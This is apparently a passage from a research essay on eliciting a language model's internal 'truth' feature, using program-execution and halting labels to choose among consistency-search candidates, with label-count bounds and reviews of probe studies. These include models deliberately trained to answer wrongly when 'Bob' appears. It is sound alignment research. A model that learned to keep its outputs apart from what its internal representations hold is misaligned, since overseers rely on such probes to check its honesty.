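For some small families of programs, mathematicians have proved an exact cutoff. The best-known family consists of Turing machines with two symbols, 0 and 1, and a tape that is endless in both directions. At each step the machine reads one cell, and the symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any such machine with n states takes before halting when started on a tape of zeros. An n-state machine that runs for more than S(n) steps from a tape of zeros will therefore never halt.

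The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. A computer can run a five-state machine for that many steps in about a second. If the machine is still running after that, the label "never halts" is certain, so $q$ in the noise formula is exactly zero.

The history of this number shows why a cutoff needs a proof. In 1983, the longest known run of a five-state machine that halts was 134,467 steps. A cutoff of 134,467 would have mislabeled at least one machine, because in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps, about 350 times as many. Nobody found a longer run over the next three decades, but 47,176,870 wasn't known to be the right cutoff until the proof appeared in 2024.

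Blanchard and colleagues reduced the more than 16 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out those that differ only in irrelevant ways, and determined whether each remaining machine halts. Most of their methods for proving that a machine never halts use the same idea as a recurrent set. They involve finding a set of situations that the machine starts in, that it can never leave and that contains no halting situation. The general methods all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines, Skelet #1, settles into an endless loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

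Blanchard and colleagues checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Earlier work relied more on people. For his proof of the fourth value, published in 1983, Allen Brady examined the last remaining machines on long printouts and concluded that they would never stop. The Coq proof confirms that he was right. Researchers can download the full list of five-state machines with their verified status, which provides halting labels that do not depend on anyone's judgement. Because the list is public, newer models may have seen parts of it in training.

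Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002), in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, found a similar result for programs that look slightly more like ordinary code. They ran all programs of up to 84 bits for a register machine, a simple computer that stores numbers in named places, and proved that any still running after 100 instructions never halts. Studying this small family in detail gave a far shorter cutoff than the general threshold of Calude and Stay, which is more than $10^{50}$ steps for 84-bit programs.

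These exact cutoffs do not extend far. With six states, some machine halts only after more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$ steps, which is longer than any computer could run. That number can be written as a tower of powers of two whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody knows whether certain other six-state machines halt, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that some of these pose hard mathematical problems. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Labeling that machine correctly would require settling a question that has been open since 1742.

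## Using execution labels to choose among truth-like features

Execution labels could supply Burns's few remaining bits in three steps:

1. The researcher runs a consistency search on unlabelled statements about programs and other subjects. Each direction counts as two candidates, because either end could mean "true", so four directions give eight.
2. The researcher generates new statements about programs that people can't follow, labels them by running the programs, and counts how often each candidate agrees with the labels.
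3. The researcher keeps the candidate with the highest score and scores it again on statements that played no part in the choice.

The last step is necessary because some candidate will always score highest, even if none of them is related to truth. If 1,024 candidates make independent random predictions, the best will score about 57% on 577 labels by luck, but only about 50% on new labels.

### How many labels the choice takes

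Suppose the best candidate's accuracy exceeds that of every rival by at least $g$. To compare it with one rival, let $D_i$ be 1 if only the best candidate is right about statement $i$, −1 if only the rival is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $D_i$ is at least $g$. The rival can tie or win on a sample of $n$ statements only if the sample average $\bar D$ is zero or less, which is at least $g$ below its expected value.

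Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. It applies to averages of independent quantities that stay within a fixed range, and for a range from −1 to 1 it gives

$$P(\bar D \le 0) \;\le\; e^{-2ng^2/2^2} \;=\; e^{-ng^2/2}$$

With $K$ candidates there are $K-1$ rivals, so the chance that at least one of them ties or wins is at most $K-1$ times as large. To keep this chance below $d$, the researcher needs

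$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2\ln\big((K-1)/d\big)}{g^2}$$

independent labels. For an error chance of 1% ($d$ = 0.01), this gives:

| Candidates | g = 0.2 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 231 | 922 | 3,685 |
| 8 | 328 | 1,311 | 5,241 |
| 1,024 | 577 | 2,308 | 9,229 |

Going from 8 candidates to 1,024 takes only 76% more labels, so Burns was right that ten remaining bits are not much worse than three. The accuracy gap matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number of labels. (The labels must be independent, so the researcher should take one statement from each of several hundred different programs.)

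The gap depends on how many outputs the model has worked out. If it has worked out a share $a$ of them, a feature for "true" is right $(1+a)/2$ of the time, while a feature for "what an unaided person would say" is right half the time on programs that nobody can follow, so the gap is $a/2$. A gap of 0.2 requires the model to have worked out 40% of the outputs. With reasoning off, DeepSeek V4 Pro works out 14.5% of outputs for longer runs, which makes the gap about 0.07. Choosing among eight candidates then takes 2,493 labels, which a program generator can easily supply.

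### Looking for disagreements

When two candidates give the same answer, $D_i$ is zero and the label does not help distinguish them. The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of statements on which the candidates disagree.

Suppose two candidates disagree on 1% of statements, and the better one is right in 80% of those cases. Its accuracy over all statements is then higher by 0.008 − 0.002 = 0.006, and choosing between the two with randomly drawn statements would take 255,843 labels. A candidate's answers depend only on the model's activations, so the researcher can find the disagreements before running any programs and label only those. Among the disagreements, the accuracy gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and 26 labels are enough.

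This shortcut makes wrong labels more dangerous. If one label in a thousand is wrong, and all the wrong ones fall among the 1% of statements on which the candidates disagree, then a tenth of the labels that decide the choice are wrong. Timeout labels on programs that halt late could cause this. The disagreements may also be unrepresentative. If most of them involve strings, for example, the winner may just be the candidate less affected by the model's trouble with strings. The researcher should check what kinds of programs the candidates disagree on before trusting the result.

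If two candidates never disagree about any program, no number of execution labels can separate them.

### An untried experiment and its nearest relative

A short search of the preprint literature found no experiment that chooses among unsupervised candidates with output-prediction statements. (It did not cover blogs and forums, where such work sometimes appears first.)

The nearest relative is a method that Canavan and colleagues tried in their stress tests. They took 128 or 256 probes that they had obtained without labels. Some were random directions, and others were the directions along which the activations for "Yes" and "No" answers differ most. They scored each probe on an easy labelled dataset of number comparisons, of the kind "one number is larger than another", and gave it a weight proportional to

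$$e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one at chance. The method averages the probes instead of picking one, but the labels have the same role as in the procedure above. It only sometimes did better than methods that used labels alone or consistency alone. Part of the reason may be that people almost never get number comparisons wrong, so these comparisons can't separate what is true from what people would say.

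### The person with a computer

Execution labels can rule out a feature that tracks what an unaided person would say, but not one that tracks what a person who ran the code would say. This is the main objection to the procedure. Anyone who runs the squaring function from the introduction will report that `f(1000)` returns 205, and the label is produced the same way. A feature that tracks such reports therefore agrees with every execution label, so longer programs and larger samples don't help.

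The difference matters on questions no program can answer, such as whether a complicated plan has a flaw its reviewers missed. A feature for "true" would give the model's best judgement, while a feature for "what a well-equipped person would say" would repeat the reviewers' mistake.

One reply is that the model may have no separate feature for what a person with a computer would report. To predict what someone will report after running a program, a model has to work out what the program does, and it gains little from storing the same answer twice. This is plausible for code, although a model trained on millions of execution traces does have a reason to represent what a run would show. Even if one feature tracks both the truth and the person's report on code, the execution labels don't show which of the two it would track on questions about plans.

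A better reply is to look for statements about programs on which a run misleads people. Termination claims can provide them. Consider this function:

```python
def w(t, i=0):
    while i != t: i += 2
```

It counts up from 0 in twos until it reaches the target `t`. For `t` = 10**18 it halts after $5 \times 10^{17}$ passes, which would take about 16 years at a billion passes per second. For `t` = 10**18 + 1 it never halts, because the target is odd and `i` is always even. Someone who only watches the two runs will see no difference between them and will probably conclude that neither halts. A short proof gives the right labels:

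| Statement | Label | Unaided person | Person who only watches the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(3) returns 2 | true | true | true |
| f(1000) returns 205 | true | no idea | true |
| w(10**18) halts | true | true, after some thought | probably false |
| w(10**18 + 1) halts | false | false, after some thought | probably false |

Only a feature for "true" should match all four labels. With statements like these, a researcher can reject features that track what an unaided person would believe or what a person who trusts whatever the screen shows would believe.

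But a person who runs the code and also notices that `i` is always even gets everything right. The problem is general, because every label has a source, and a feature for "what that source would show" always matches the label. Adding proofs to execution rules out one rival feature and leaves a more elaborate one. Each addition still helps, because a model seems less likely to have a ready-made feature for "what a person with an interpreter and a proof would say" than one for "what people would say". The more elaborate feature would also do less harm, because it would be wrong only where all of these methods fail.

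The researcher can also change who is speaking. Suppose the prompt mentions that Bob ran the function on a faulty computer and got 305. A candidate feature that tracks Bob's report will mark "f(1000) returns 305" as true, but the execution label for that statement is false, so the researcher can reject the candidate. This test rules out only features that depend on the people in the prompt. A feature that tracks what people with working computers generally say would still pass.

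### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name Bob appears. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he marks 23 + 45 = 78 as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false. They trained 96 of these models, one for each combination of twelve datasets and eight base models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

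Probes trained on Alice's prompts can learn either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. The two agree on all of Alice's examples, just as "true" and "what a person who ran the code would say" agree on every execution label. Bob's prompts separate the correct answer from the model's output, so Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest examples and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. They scored the results on a scale where 0% matches a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 100% matches a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

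The best probe trained with labels reached 75%, so it mostly matched the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. To choose a layer without using Bob's examples, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one whose advantage over guessing on the training task was at least 95% of the best layer's.

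CCS reached 54% when it used only Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when it used all the examples, including hard ones and Bob's. This is evidence against the idea that unlabelled hard questions help consistency searches, and a reason to be careful about which statements go into the search for candidates. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 67% to about zero when the prompts varied in style, and recovered to 52% when the varied prompts all ended with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct.

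Another of their results is more favourable to the procedure. CCS probes that did well on Alice's easy examples usually also did well on Bob's hard ones, and this was less reliably true of probes trained on labels. Accuracy on statements that a researcher can check may therefore predict accuracy on harder statements better for a candidate found by consistency than for a probe fitted to the labels. Mallen and colleagues also reversed any CCS probe that scored below chance on labelled examples, in effect using labels to choose between just two candidates.

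The experiment separates the correct answer from what the model will output, but not from what an informed person would say, because Alice's answers are both correct and what an informed person would say. The mistakes also follow simple rules that the researchers added by further training, so a model that learned human errors from its original training data may behave differently.

### When another feature is more prominent

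A candidate feature that performs best on neutral statements about code may stop tracking truth when the text contains something more striking. Canavan and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and altered one of the two, chosen at random. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with the altered solution. In another, the solution had extra punctuation marks, and in a third, it was in a different tense.

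The character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while punctuation usually changed it by less than five and tense by less than two. The methods included prompting, consistency searches and a probe trained on the labelled number comparisons. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model, Llama 3.1 8B, represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

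The number-comparison probe was also among the methods that followed political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, so labels from a formal subject did not keep it on truth when another property stood out. The number comparisons did not force the probe to ignore opinions, but execution statements could. A researcher can add "Alice thinks that this is right" to half of the true statements and half of the false ones, so that a candidate feature that tracks Alice's opinion scores 50%. The same method works for any other distraction, but only if the researcher has thought of it.

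In another test, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. An ideal method would score close to 100%, and one that was equally confident about both would score about 50%. Every method that used no labels, or labels only from the easy dataset, scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics itself.

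Burns had hoped to recognise the feature that represents human opinion by its uncertain scores on questions too hard for people. The result counts against this approach, since these methods gave confident scores even where there was nothing to know. It is not conclusive, because the two kinds of text are so different that some methods picked up which dataset a statement came from. Execution labels cannot show how a candidate feature scores claims that are neither true nor false, because every execution statement is one or the other. The researcher has to include such claims separately and check that the chosen feature gives them middling scores.

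### Probes for correct code

Several 2026 studies tested probes for a related property, whether a program is correct. The thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a common way to obtain the data. A model writes programs for benchmark problems. The researcher labels each program using the benchmark's test suites, then passes it through the same model again to record the activations.

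These labels come from execution, but they indicate whether a program meets its specification. If a program should return 7 but returns 5, the program is incorrect, but the statement that it returns 5 is true. A probe for correct programs must therefore depend on both the problem and the code. The studies show how well a feature learned on one kind of code transfers to another, but they are only indirect evidence about claims about a program's output.

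A probe can easily predict execution labels for the wrong reason. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 444 problems from LiveCodeBench. He trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the program the model was about to write would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, and it still reached 0.842 after he removed the linear effect of length from the activations. The model had not yet written the program, so the probe must have relied on something about the problem, perhaps just its difficulty.

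The same explanation fits much of what Campos and colleagues found, since their probes were much better at recognising hard problems than at comparing programs for the same problem. They used two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and compared a probe with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the program passes its tests:

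| Model and method | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.696 | 0.691 |

BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries, while LiveCodeBench contains contest problems. Programs in BigCodeBench are harder to judge, which explains part of the drop between the two benchmarks regardless of transfer. Even a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.688 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.649 for gpt-oss. When only the programming language changed, the probes lost between 0.09 and 0.17, while confidence hardly changed. This eliminated the probe's advantage over confidence on gpt-oss.

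Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. Moving the probes from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench lowered their scores from 0.699 to 0.480 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.829 to 0.478 for gpt-oss, which is no better than guessing.

They then tried to find the part of the activations that causes the verdict. The method copies a six-dimensional part of the activations from one input into another and searches for the part that makes the model switch to the first input's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only this part predicted more reliably in a new language whether the verdict was right (0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe). This did not help for gpt-oss. At some of its layers, copying this part produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases, yet a probe on it barely distinguished right verdicts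 from wrong ones (0.52 to 0.58). A feature can thus control what a model answers without showing whether the answer is right. Trying to avoid labels by choosing the candidate with the most influence on the model's answers might well select a feature that represents what the model would answer rather than what is true.

### Pairs that are too alike

The result most relevant to execution statements comes from matched pairs of correct and faulty programs. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, suspected that correctness probes pick up incidental differences between good and bad programs, such as variable names and style. To remove those differences, they introduced a single fault into each correct program, for example by changing `a + b` to `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept only the altered programs that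 failed their tests. They then used the pairs to calculate a direction in the activations of each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The direction separated new pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench with 83.3% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 19.6% when used to pick the correct program from four different attempts at the same task, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A direction calculated from incorrect programs written by models, with all their incidental differences, had 56.7% accuracy on this task.

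Some of the loss came from reading the wrong layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using real attempts, accuracy rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Adding reworded versions of the faulty programs with the same fault made no difference. The loss was much smaller on HumanEval, a simpler benchmark, where accuracy was 47.6% for single-fault pairs and 52.8% for real attempts. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a slightly damaged copy is different from judging independent attempts.

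Execution statements usually come in pairs that are just as similar, since "f(1000) returns 205" and "f(1000) returns 305" differ in one digit. Pairing is worth keeping because it removes surface clues. But a candidate could score best on such pairs by responding to altered outputs, however the model represents alteration, and then fail on statements that weren't made by altering others. The risk is smaller than in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, because they built a direction from the pairs, while the selection procedure can only pick one that the consistency search has already found.

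A sensible precaution is to take false outputs from all four sources (models' wrong answers, runs on other inputs, runs of altered programs and random edits) and require the same candidate to come out best on each. With eight candidates, a gap of 0.2 on each source and a 1% total chance of error, this takes 397 labels per source, or 1,588 in total. The statements should also include claims about variables, exceptions and termination as well as outputs.

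The wording around the statement also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues sometimes added an instruction to consider how correct the code was. On BigCodeBench, one type of direction calculated from prompts with that instruction picked the right program 63% to 69% of the time when the test prompts also contained it, and 37% to 55% of the time when they did not. A researcher should therefore use the same closing question for code and every other subject. Otherwise, the effect of a wording change could be mistaken for the feature failing to carry over.

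### From code to other subjects

The formula for the number of labels applies only to statements drawn in the same way as the labelled ones. A thousand labels about Python functions can almost certainly identify the best candidate for Python functions, but the inequality gives no guarantee for statements about medicine or history.

A chosen feature may well carry over from code to other subjects better than a trained probe. Choosing among eight candidates uses only three bits of information from the labels, too little to fit the feature to code. The researcher can also run the consistency search on statements about many subjects and keep only features that are consistent on all of them. A search using only code might return one of the specialised truth directions that Ying and colleagues found alongside general ones.

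The results could be uneven, as they were for the number-comparison probe in the stress tests. Canavan and colleagues also used that probe to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and on Llama 3.1 70B it reached an AUROC of 0.87. No other method without labels for the task scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. So a direction learned from comparing numbers can be useful on a very different subject. But the probe reached only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the PolitiFact test. Larger models may have a more general feature for truth, but two models and two tasks are too few to tell.

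The direct test is to choose a candidate feature using code, then check it on other subjects where the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of the statement. These could include mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs, or events after the model's training. If the same candidate performs best on several unrelated subjects, it is more likely to work on a subject without labels. If the best candidate changes with each subject, the search has probably not found a general feature for truth.

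Such subjects can also help separate "true" from "what a person who ran the code would say". In one task from Wen and colleagues, the question is which of two blog posts a man wrote. Running code helps little with this unless the code contains a model of its own, so a feature for "what a person who ran the code would say" should be right about as often as the annotators, who managed 60%. If a feature for "true" matched the tuned model's 80%, the gap would be 20 percentage points, and 231 labels would separate the two. The bloggers supplied those labels themselves, so "what the blogger would say" would also agree with all of them. But a single feature would have to match the interpreter's output on code and the blogger's own account on blog posts, and the simplest description of such a feature is "true".
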